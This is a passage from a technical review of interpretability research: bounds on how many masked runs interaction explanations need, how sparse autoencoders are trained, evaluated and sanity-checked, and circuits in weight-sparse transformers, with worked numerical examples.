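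An uncorrected surrogate can still be useful. *SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* (2025) reports that when a sparse Fourier approximation replaces a model, the approximation error limits how much the SHAP values change. A surrogate that fits well therefore gives single inputs about the same credit as the original model. Individual AND effects are less reliable, because converting a Fourier coefficient for five inputs into AND effects multiplies its error by up to 32.

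### How many runs an explanation needs

Better algorithms cannot reduce the number of masked runs indefinitely. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, April 2026) treats masking as communication over a noisy channel. The message is the set of k important features among d, each masked run is one use of the channel, and the explanation method has to decode the message from the outputs.

There are 66 ways to choose two features from 12, so identifying the right pair takes log₂ 66, or about 6 bits of information. For large d, the requirement is roughly k log₂(d/k) bits. If one run can supply at most C bits, the number of runs T must satisfy

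T > (k / C) × log₂(d/k)

With Gaussian noise, each run gives at most ½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance) bits of information, or half a bit if the two variances are equal. Finding ten important features among 1,000 takes about 78 bits by exact count, so at that rate it needs at least 156 runs. If a method uses fewer runs than this limit requires, its probability of error approaches 1 as the problem grows, however much computing power it uses.

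Karakaya and Ercetin also argue that a decoder that tries every possible set of k features succeeds whenever the required rate is below C. This claim is less well supported than the lower limit, because their C counts all the information a run reveals about the explanation, including how strong each feature is, and that information does not necessarily help identify the features.

In a simulation with 12 features, two of them important, the exhaustive decoder began to succeed near the predicted number of runs. LASSO, which resembles LIME, needed more runs, and ordinary regression, which resembles SHAP, needed the most. A second experiment divided a photograph of an astronaut into regions and used 300 runs to locate the face. The explanation became unreliable at around 150 regions and collapsed near 300. The paper attributes this to the limits of the channel, but a regression without sparsity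 has trouble anyway when there are as many unknowns as runs. The model being explained was the total brightness of the face plus noise, not a neural network.

The theory assumes that a sparse, additive explanation exists and treats any departure from it as noise. Interactions are such departures, so the formula does not cover them directly, but the same counting argument gives a rough estimate of how many runs are needed to find them. Specifying 100 interactions of up to five words in a 1,000-word text takes about 3,800 bits. If each run supplied one bit, finding them would take at least 3,800 runs, about a tenth of what SPEX uses.

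*Tight L∞ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials* (2026) covers recovering Fourier terms directly, with no limit on their order. Without noise, recovering s terms among n inputs takes roughly s × n runs. With noise, and a permitted error of ε on every mask, the number of runs is proportional to n × s²/ε², so either doubling the number of terms or halving the permitted error quadruples it. Even slight noise in the outputs therefore means that long lists of terms take many runs to recover, and methods limited to fewer runs will tend to return short lists.

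### Random masks and the complete text

A good fit on new masks is evidence of sparsity, because no short list of terms could predict random outputs. In the Fourier basis, if the listed coefficients are exact, R² is their share of the sum of all squared coefficients, excluding the constant. An R² of 0.71 leaves 29% of the variation unexplained because of missing terms and errors in the estimated coefficients. The missing terms could be a few large ones or millions of tiny ones.

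But this evidence covers only the sampled masks. SPEX and ProxySPEX make each word visible about half the time, so nearly every mask of a 1,000-word text leaves between 450 and 550 words visible. Suppose the prediction on the complete text depended on an AND of 20 words. All 20 would be visible in only about one mask in a million, so a test set of 10,000 masks would almost certainly include no such mask. R² could then be nearly perfect even if the surrogate missed the main reason for the prediction. Low-order interactions may dominate these results partly because random masks rarely show all the words in a high-order interaction together.

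ProxySHAP's usual sampling is better in this respect. It makes every number of visible inputs equally likely, so about one mask in 21 would leave all the words in a 20-word AND visible.

Lou and colleagues go further, arguing that their AND and OR interactions are faithful as the model's "primitive inference patterns" because so few of them match its outputs on so many masked prompts. However, an accurate list of Fourier terms would match the same outputs with different groups of words, so the match cannot show which list, if either, the model's calculations follow.

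Tests that go beyond masking help more. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was between exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. This shows that the model used the right evidence, but not how it combined the sentences.

In another test, GPT-4o mini received a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. It answered wrongly 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", but Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that replacing them with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX found a four-way interaction between both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever". When the researchers replaced all four words with synonyms, the model almost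 never failed. Replacing only "pulling" and "lever" would show whether the error depends on all four.

Llama 3.2 3B failed about as often on the same question, but SPEX found different interactions, including one among the words "you haven't yet". Deleting the sentence containing those words raised the model's accuracy only from 11.8% to 20.8%, so most of its errors had other causes.

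## Sparse autoencoders and the search for sparse features in dense activations

The methods for finding interactions compare a network's outputs on masked inputs, without using its internal activations. A sparse autoencoder is trained to approximate the activations of one layer as a sum of a few learned directions. If each direction represents one concept, a layer where nearly every unit is active could still contain only a few active concepts at a time.

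### More features than units

The idea behind these autoencoders is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction in activation space and using only a few features at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where x is the list of n activations, each f is the direction of one feature, and each a is that feature's strength on the current input. The number of features m is much larger than n, and most of the strengths are zero.

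Three features can share two units if their directions are, for example,

f₁ = (0.8, 0.6), f₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), f₃ = (0, −1)

Feature 1 at strength 2 gives the activations (1.6, 1.2), so both units are active although only one feature is. Adding feature 2 at strength 1 gives (1, 2). The first unit responds to both features, so its activation alone does not show which is present.

Two units allow only two perpendicular directions, so the third has to overlap with the others. One can estimate a feature's strength by multiplying the activations by its direction entry by entry and adding the products. For the activations (1, 2), this gives the correct strengths of 2 and 1 for features 1 and 2, because their directions are perpendicular. But when features 1 and 3 both have a strength of 1, the activations are (0.8, −0.4), and the estimate for each feature is only 0.4. Superposition works well only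 if overlapping features rarely occur together, so the hypothesis depends on features being sparse.

### Learning the directions

In a real network, nobody knows the directions. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn them from a large sample of activations. Its hidden units are called latents, which distinguishes them from the features they are supposed to match. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give its two steps as

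z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the activations x into a list of latent strengths z, and the decoder turns that list into a reconstruction x̂. Each latent has one direction in W_dec, and together the directions form the dictionary. The b terms are constants, and σ is an activation function such as ReLU. The classic version minimises

‖x − x̂‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the latent strengths, which pushes many of them to zero.

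A TopK autoencoder needs no penalty because it keeps the K largest strengths and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to the average over a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and sets any strength below it to zero.

Suppose an autoencoder has learned the three directions above, uses them in both the encoder and the decoder, and has no constants. For the activations (1, 2), the encoder computes 2, 1 and −2. ReLU turns the −2 into zero, and the decoder returns exactly (1, 2). With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. A TopK autoencoder with K = 1 keeps only the first latent and returns (1.6, 1.2), which has a squared error of 1.

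Dictionaries used in practice are far larger. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 latents for a layer of Gemma-2-2B that has 2,304 activations. In one typical setting, about 160 latents were active at a time.

The method comes from models of vision that neuroscientists developed in the 1990s. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied it to the small language model Pythia-70M. By 2024, researchers had trained autoencoders on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet and found latents for things as specific as the Golden Gate Bridge.

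### Who sets the number of active latents

The activations (1, 2) have two active latents with ReLU and one with K = 1, although the network and the input are the same. The penalty λ also controls the number of active latents. If an autoencoder could choose the best strengths for these activations, the penalty would lower each of the two strengths by λ/2, but not below zero.

| λ | Strengths of latents 1 and 2 | Active latents | Squared error |
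|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.95 and 0.95 | 2 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 5 |

Researchers largely set an autoencoder's L0 count, the average number of latents active at once, through their training choices, so it does not by itself show how many concepts the network uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* used a sparsity penalty of 0.00086 in one experiment and 0.00032 in another. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on the same layer with averages of 80, 115, 160, 225 and 320 active latents.

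In some autoencoder designs, the data can still influence how many latents are active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated artificial activations in which 11 features were active on average. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, JumpReLU autoencoders settled near an L0 of 11, meaning that about 11 latents were active on average. A TopK autoencoder cannot adjust to the data in this way, because its limit on active latents is fixed in advance.

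### The trade-off with reconstruction error

Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by plotting its reconstruction error against its L0. The error generally shrinks as more latents become active, so the curve doesn't single out a best L0. Researchers often prefer whichever autoencoder has the smaller error at a given L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that choosing the dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error at a given L0 can reject the correct one. They built activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained an autoencoder with an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an autoencoder with the true features and the same L0 limit.

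A smaller example shows how a wrong dictionary can have a lower error than the correct one. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a strength of 1 whenever they are present. They occur together on half of all inputs, and each occurs alone on a tenth. If only one latent can be active, the correct dictionary misses one feature whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.5. If the second latent instead points halfway between the two features, it reconstructs the joint cases perfectly. The squared error is then 0.5 when feature 2 occurs alone and zero otherwise, so the average falls to 0.05, but the second latent no longer stands for a single feature.

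Features that rarely occur together cause the opposite distortion. If Harry Potter almost never appears in texts about French poetry, a latent for French poetry may acquire a negative "Harry Potter" component. In the artificial data, setting L0 too low damaged every latent, while setting it too high left many of them correct. Raising a low L0 later in training did not fully repair the latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for the right L0 in real models by measuring how much the dictionary's directions overlap. When the L0 is wrong, latents become mixed and share components, which raises the average overlap. In the artificial data, the overlap was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when the L0 fell below about 200. Simple classifiers that used the latents to detect known concepts also worked best near that value. Many published autoencoders have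 an L0 below 100, which would be too low by this measure.

The estimate of 200 is rough. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, overlap was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK but 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. At an L0 of 750, some BatchTopK latents seemed to be active too often and others too rarely, so a single limit may not suit the whole dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values.

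### Description length and human labels

Another approach treats an explanation as a compressed message and looks for the shortest one. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, count the bits needed to transmit an activation with a fixed accuracy:

total = log₂ C(G, k) + bits for the strengths + bits for the remaining error + (bits for the dictionary) / N

Here G is the number of dictionary entries, k is the number that are active, and C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose them. Specifying which two of eight entries are active, for example, takes log₂ 28, or about 4.8 bits. The bits needed to describe the dictionary are divided among the N activations. Each additional active entry usually increases the first two terms and reduces the third, so the total can have a minimum even though the error keeps falling.

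Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that an earlier method based on description length cannot choose the L0 for a given dictionary size, because it compares only autoencoders with nearly equal errors. Fel and colleagues' formula handles unequal errors by adding a term for the remaining error, but it still requires someone to choose the accuracy. Fel and colleagues chose it by degrading the activations of DINOv3, an image model, until its performance on three tasks suffered. The activations could lose about 20% of their variance before the model became worse at classifying images or dividing them into regions, but only about 10% before it became worse at estimating depth. The best description can therefore depend on the task.

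Human labels are another reference for choosing an autoencoder's sparsity and dictionary size. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) note in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that small changes in either can produce very different dictionaries with similar errors. They take the directions of human-labelled concepts from a concept bottleneck model and ask whether a few latents can reproduce each one. They report a "sweet spot" of sparsity and dictionary size where this works best. However, the reference contains only concepts that people thought to label, so a setting that recovers them well may not be right for the rest of the network.

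### Autoencoders with random parts

Even with the correct L0, an autoencoder may not find the true features. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only three features, although it explained about 67% of the variance.

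They then made some features much more common than others, as in real data. Every type of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three types recovered only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. This test was harder than the one in which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recovered every feature. That test had only 50 features in a 100-dimensional space, so their directions could all be perpendicular and did not have to overlap.

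A large enough dictionary can describe activations sparsely regardless of what its directions mean. For example, if a layer has two units and the dictionary has eight directions evenly spaced around a circle, every activation lies within 22.5 degrees of one of them, so one latent can always explain at least 85% of the activation's squared length. A real dictionary cannot cover thousands of dimensions this thoroughly, so experiments are needed to find out how well arbitrary directions work there.

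Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with three restricted versions of the autoencoder. One kept its decoder directions fixed at their random starting values, and another kept its encoder directions fixed at theirs. The third let each decoder direction move, but only within about 37 degrees of its random start. The table gives their summary figures.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
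|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These controls still learn a lot. An autoencoder with random decoder directions can learn when to use each one, and a turn of 37 degrees leaves considerable room to adapt in 2,304 dimensions. The results show that good scores and a low L0 together are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features, though they do not show that trained latents are meaningless.

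### Autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They compared trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with versions whose weights were random. All the main autoencoders were TopK with K = 32, so the L0 was the same for trained and random models.

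To score the latents, a second language model described what activated each one. It then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in new texts activated the latent. In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar, especially for the larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random code, so the network could not recognise repeated words. The scores then fell to about chance.

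This control suggests where the structure comes from. Text is already sparse, since any given word or topic is absent from most passages, and a random network can pass that sparsity on. If x is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a random table of weights W gives a sum of the same few features with new directions:

Wx = a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂) + …

The strengths do not change, so an autoencoder can find sparse structure that the network did not learn. In small artificial tests, random networks with ReLU units even made their inputs look sparser.

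Latents in random models tended to respond to a single word, such as "trainers" or "tasks", while in trained models the range of words that activated a latent tended to widen from the early layers to the later ones. A measure of how widely each latent's activation spreads over different words distinguished trained from random models better than the interpretability scores did. Heap and colleagues conclude that the standard scores are insufficient, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks.

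### Using latents to detect concepts

If latents match the concepts a network uses, they should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or a tweet expressed happiness. For each task, they selected up to 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two answers and trained a probe on those latents alone. They compared these probes with five standard methods trained on the original activations, mainly in Gemma-2-9B.

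The comparison simulated a researcher who tries several methods on each task and keeps the one that does best on held-out data. With plenty of balanced training data, the researcher would choose the latents for only 14 of the 113 tasks. Including them as an option slightly lowered average performance on new examples. The latents gave no average benefit when training examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons, ordinary regression on the original activations also did better than the latents when some labels were wrong or when the test data differed from the training data, for example by being in another language.

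Latents contain no information that is absent from the activations, so with ample data, probes trained on latents should not outperform probes trained on activations. Tests with few examples are more informative, because if one or two latents matched each concept, a probe on the latents would have little left to learn and should need fewer examples.

Probes performed better when the autoencoder had a larger L0, and also when the probes used more latents. Both results are consistent with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's view that many autoencoders are too sparse. They may also mean that many concepts are spread over several latents.

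### Concepts with a shape

Some concepts do not fit a single direction because they vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined activations for days, years, ages, colours and temperatures in Llama-3.1-8B. The values of each concept lie along a curved line or surface, called a manifold, with similar values close together. The days of the week, for example, form a loop. When the researchers gradually moved activations from one day's position to the next, the model's predictions also changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

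An autoencoder could represent such a loop with seven latents, one for each day, so that only one is active at a time. It could also use three latents spaced evenly around the circle, which could reach every position, though most positions would need two of them active. The first version has the lower L0, but it doesn't show that Wednesday lies between Tuesday and Thursday. A low L0 can therefore result from splitting one concept into many latents.

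Bhalla and colleagues tested five types of autoencoder with an L0 of 64, 128 or 256. All five spread each concept over many partly redundant latents, which they call dilution, rather than representing the manifolds with a small fixed group of latents. For example, some latents for calendar years responded to the last digit and became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. In artificial data made from 48 known shapes, autoencoders came closer to a compact representation at about K = 4 than at smaller or larger values.

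Fel and colleagues propose a different dictionary, in which each entry is a block of several directions. A whole block is active or inactive, but the activation can lie anywhere within an active block. Specifying which entries are active then takes fewer bits. Choosing one of eight two-direction blocks takes 3 bits, while choosing any two of the same 16 directions separately takes about 6.9.

By their measure, blocks of two to four directions described DINOv3's activations in fewer bits than single directions did, at every dictionary size and sparsity level they compared. Blocks that could use up to 16 dimensions occupied only about three on average. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, one block covered curves at all the angles for which earlier researchers had found separate neurons and latents.

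On artificial mixtures of known shapes, the blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. This comparison favours blocks because the data have the structure they were designed to capture. The Fel and Bhalla teams also share many members, and both are centred on Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. Despite these limitations, the evidence for manifolds is a reason not to equate active latents with active concepts.

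### One latent or several

Concepts without a curved shape may also need several latents. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of examples and look for latents that are active on exactly those examples. They measure the match with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls with missed examples and false alarms. They count a group of latents as active only when every latent in it is active.

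A ReLU latent is active on one side of a single flat boundary in activation space. If other concepts surround the target concept, isolating it takes several boundaries. In an artificial two-dimensional example, the score for a surrounded concept rose from 0.405 with one ReLU latent to 0.887 with seven.

The researchers then tested 15 real concepts, ten of them classes of photograph and five of them star ratings for review sentences. With ReLU autoencoders, the best match for 13 of the 15 was a group of several latents. When the researchers included TopK autoencoders, the best match for 12 of the 15 was a single TopK latent.

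These results fit together because a TopK latent is active only if it is also among the K strongest. The other latents therefore add boundaries to the region where it is active, which can have a more complicated shape than a ReLU latent's region. A single TopK latent may match "tench", a kind of fish, only because many other latents outrank it on different photographs, so counting it as one simple component would leave out their contribution.

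The number of latents per concept also rose with L0, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.82 among autoencoders of the same size. The researchers added latents in order of their individual scores, so a better group may exist. The sample of fifteen labelled concepts is also small.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses the same geometry to reach a more general conclusion, that the choice of autoencoder affects which concepts researchers can find as well as how many. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate, while TopK autoencoders suit concepts that lie at different angles and all need the same number of dimensions. A concept that breaks an autoencoder's assumptions may not appear in its dictionary.

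Latents in language-model autoencoders can also be easy to mislabel. Zhang, Lin and colleagues examined 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and looked for latents that respond to words starting with a particular letter. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of the matching words. Only 5% of these latents came close to matching the letter. The one for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox". The autoencoder seems to have learned something close to the human concept, roughly "this letter near the start".

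### Latents and interactions

Latents and interactions both offer a short list of concepts for a dense network, but they describe different objects.

| | Latents | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Each item | A direction in one layer's activations | A group of input variables |
| Data needed | The activations | The outputs on masked inputs |
| Source of the list | One dictionary for all inputs, with a few entries active on each | A separate list for each input |
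| What the items add up to | The activations, with some error | The output on every masked version of the input |
| Choices that affect the count | K or the penalty, and the dictionary size | The threshold, the baseline and often a penalty |

A latent can coincide with an AND interaction. Suppose n is 1 if "not" is visible and 0 otherwise, and s is 1 if "smart" is visible and 0 otherwise. A latent with strength ReLU(n + s − 1) is active only when both words are visible. If the output depends on this latent alone, the network has one AND interaction, which is between the same two words.

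Interactions and active latents can also differ greatly, so a network with few of one need not have few of the other. One latent may respond to the name of any weekday, while the interactions involve "Monday" in one sentence and "Tuesday" in another. Masking the single word "Wednesday" may change a dozen latents that together represent the loop of weekdays, even though the word has only one effect of its own on the output.

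An autoencoder's dictionary has the advantage that researchers can examine the same latent on any input, whereas an interaction between the third and seventh words of a sentence has no obvious counterpart in a sentence with different words. But reconstructing a layer accurately does not show how the network uses that layer. A latent can be active without affecting the output, while every interaction is defined by its effect on the output.

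### Whether latents transfer

Zhang, Ren and Lou hold that interactions, unlike single neurons, transfer between inputs and models. They also argue that the whole network encodes an interaction, rather than any particular neuron. They cite an early paper on sparse autoencoders but report no tests of autoencoder latents.

The part of their claim that concerns inputs does not carry over easily to latents. All inputs share one dictionary, so a latent can recur on any of them by design. This does not guarantee that it has the same meaning each time, as the latent for "b" shows.

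Their claim about models is more relevant, because latents, like neurons, have no natural counterparts in another network. Rocchi and colleagues report that even for a single network, retraining an autoencoder with slightly different settings can produce a very different dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds explain some of this instability, since there are many equally good ways to divide a loop into pieces. Two runs of the AND-OR method can also give mostly different lists of interactions.

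A fair test would compare latents by the inputs that activate them, not by their directions. Two latents in different models would match if they were active on the same words in the same texts. This would be closer to how researchers compare interactions between models, which is by matching groups of input words.

No published study appears to have measured both input interactions and autoencoder latents on the same model. The nearest is *PolySAE* (2026), which models interactions between latents rather than between inputs. It adds terms for combinations of latents to the decoder, so that two latents together can represent more than the sum of what each represents alone. If these terms improve the reconstruction, a list of active latents leaves out part of what the layer represents.

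Existing methods would allow a direct comparison. Researchers could extract the interactions for a sentence, switch off one latent at a time, and extract them again. If latents are the parts from which a network builds its interactions, switching one off should remove a few related interactions and leave the rest almost unchanged. If most of the interactions changed every time, the two methods would divide the network's behaviour in different ways.

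## Training networks with sparse weights instead

A sparse autoencoder is used to separate concepts that a network has already mixed together. Another option is to train a network with so few connections that it can't mix them much. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with small language models for Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*.

### Keeping only the largest weights

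After every training step, Gao and colleagues keep the largest weights in each matrix, by absolute value, and set the rest to zero. If a matrix contains 0.9, −0.4, 0.05 and 0.01 and the limit is two weights, only 0.9 and −0.4 remain. The limit starts high and falls over the first half of training. A weight set to zero can become non-zero again if a later step makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights is non-zero.

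The models also limit activations, but less strictly. Wherever a layer reads or writes, only the largest quarter of the values stay non-zero. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between accuracy and circuit size, but too much made it worse.

A circuit here consists of nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream (the running list of numbers that passes from layer to layer). An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes.

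The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two possible next tokens (words or pieces of code). In one task, it must close a string (a piece of quoted text) with either a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the fewest nodes that kept the error below a target. It froze the other nodes at their average activation on ordinary code, a procedure called mean ablation.

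Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely reduced performance on the task.

Enlarging a network while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. Training on more text also improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

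### How a sparse model closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in three steps:

1. In the first layer, two neurons process the opening quotation mark. They produce a "quote detector", which is positive for both kinds of mark, and a "quote type classifier", which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the quote detector as its key, which determines where the head takes information from. The head therefore attends to the opening mark.
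3. The head uses the quote type classifier as its value, which is the information it copies. A positive value favours a closing double mark, and a negative value favours a single one.

The circuit's four main components have 41 edges in the whole network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Because there are so few connections, Gao and colleagues hope people could trace such a circuit without starting from a particular task.

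Sparse weights simplify the calculation here, but they do not make the decision depend on fewer inputs. The two versions of each test input differ only in the opening mark, so switching that token flips the prediction of any model that solves the task. If one version is the query and the other is the reference, SEV+ and SEV− are both 1, whether the model is dense or sparse.

Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket detector" over the preceding tokens. Suppose the detector is 1 at every open bracket and 0 elsewhere. After ten tokens, the average is 0.2 for a nested list with two open brackets and 0.1 for a flat list with one. After 40 tokens, the average for the nested list is 0.05, so the model should incorrectly predict one closing bracket, as it would for a flat list.

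The unpruned model did make this mistake on long lists. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite mistake. The researchers had predicted both errors from the circuit, which is better evidence that the model uses the circuit than a good score after pruning.

### From sparse weights to sparse activations

Sparser weights also led to sparser activations in the residual stream, which the limit on activations does not directly control. The values there are rarely exactly zero, so Gao and colleagues measured their kurtosis, which rose as the weights became sparser. Kurtosis is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. For example, it is 1 for a list with equal numbers of 1s and −1s, and about 8 for nine 0s and a single 1.

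Sparse activations do not require sparse weights, however. The transformers that Li and colleagues measured had sparse activations after ordinary training.

In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao distinguishes activation sparsity and weight sparsity from circuit sparsity, which means that most features have no connection to most others. Sparse weights guarantee circuit sparsity if the features are the network's own neurons and channels. In a dense network, two concepts that never interact can still have a strong connection between them, because many concepts share the same channels. A team at Anthropic, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, calls such connections interference weights and hopes to find a way to remove them from dense models.

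Sparse models also have more weights that people can explain individually. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one non-zero weight at a time and asked a language model to write a rule for when the removal mattered. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. For example, one weight in the OpenAI model mattered only at the words "import" and "from".

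| Model | Non-zero weights that reliably passed on new text |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of the same design, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

The percentages depend on which language model writes the rules, but the ranking of the four models stays the same. Even in the best model, about 85% of the non-zero weights have no reliable rule. The rules also don't explain what a weight computes, only when it matters.

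Another measure of simplicity gives the opposite result. A node is easier to explain if it is either on or off, so Gao and colleagues restricted each node in a circuit to two values. This restriction generally did less harm to models with more non-zero weights, although their circuits were larger.

### The cost of zeros

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights do not form such blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on regular blocks but about 60 trillion on other calculations. Gao and colleagues therefore think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

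Even so, the concepts are not fully separate. In circuits for harder tasks, a concept is often spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models.

A year later, in their November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues still describe keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters as a challenge. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models with about 416 million parameters to predict steps in computer-checked proofs. At most 90% of their weights were zero, leaving about 42 million or more non-zero weights, so these models were far less sparse than OpenAI's sparsest.

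### Circuits that the full model does not use

Mean ablation is an imperfect test of a circuit because it replaces varying activations with constants. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with values it takes on other inputs. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass this test.

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) shows that pruning can create a behaviour that the full model does not have. Drori trained sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually had smaller circuits than a dense model. Drori then ran the pruning algorithm on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, compared with about ten nodes for the ordinary task of choosing between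 "he" and "she".

Some circuits for ordinary tasks were also wrong. In one task, a sentence mentioned two people of opposite genders, and the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first. Drori ran the pruning algorithm 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time then.

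Circuit size also depends on the stand-in values for removed nodes, just as the number of interactions depends on the baseline. Drori used zeros because they gave smaller circuits. With average activations, the "he" or "she" task needed about 100 nodes instead of ten.

Drori blames the pruning algorithm and draws no conclusion about sparse training. But the 16-fold difference in circuit size also comes from pruning, and that difference would be more convincing if it persisted with a method that rejects unfaithful circuits.

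### Bridges to dense models

Gao and colleagues also used sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with bridges connecting them at each layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that converts them back. The bridge works like a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations.

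The training penalises inaccurate conversions. It also penalises differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids, which take their early layers from one model and their later layers from the other.

In one experiment, the researchers gave the dense model a string that began with a double quotation mark. They calculated how the sparse model's channel for quote type would change if the mark were a single one, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply.

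In Python, a colon follows "while True" but not "return True". In the second experiment, the researchers changed a channel that distinguishes the two cases, which made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", though the effect was weaker.

These edits show that the dense model uses directions in its activations that correspond to channels in the sparse model, but not that it computes them with equally small circuits. Training had also pushed the two models to match, and both had only four layers.

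### Writing dense weights as a sum of components

Parameter decomposition does not require a new network. It writes a dense network's weights as a sum of components, only a few of which should matter on any one input. In the first version, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), each component was as large as the whole network. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost by splitting each weight matrix into simpler pieces:

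W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

A component's list v determines what it reads from the incoming activations, and its list u determines where it writes the result. A component can be dense, with non-zero entries throughout the matrix.

The linear network at the start of this report has a first layer with the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). It can be split into two components:

- Component 1 has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), so it sends x1 to both hidden units.
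- Component 2 has the rows (0, 1) and (0, −1), so it sends x2 to one unit and −x2 to the other.

All four weights in the layer are non-zero, but the output always equals x1, so removing any part of component 2 has no effect.

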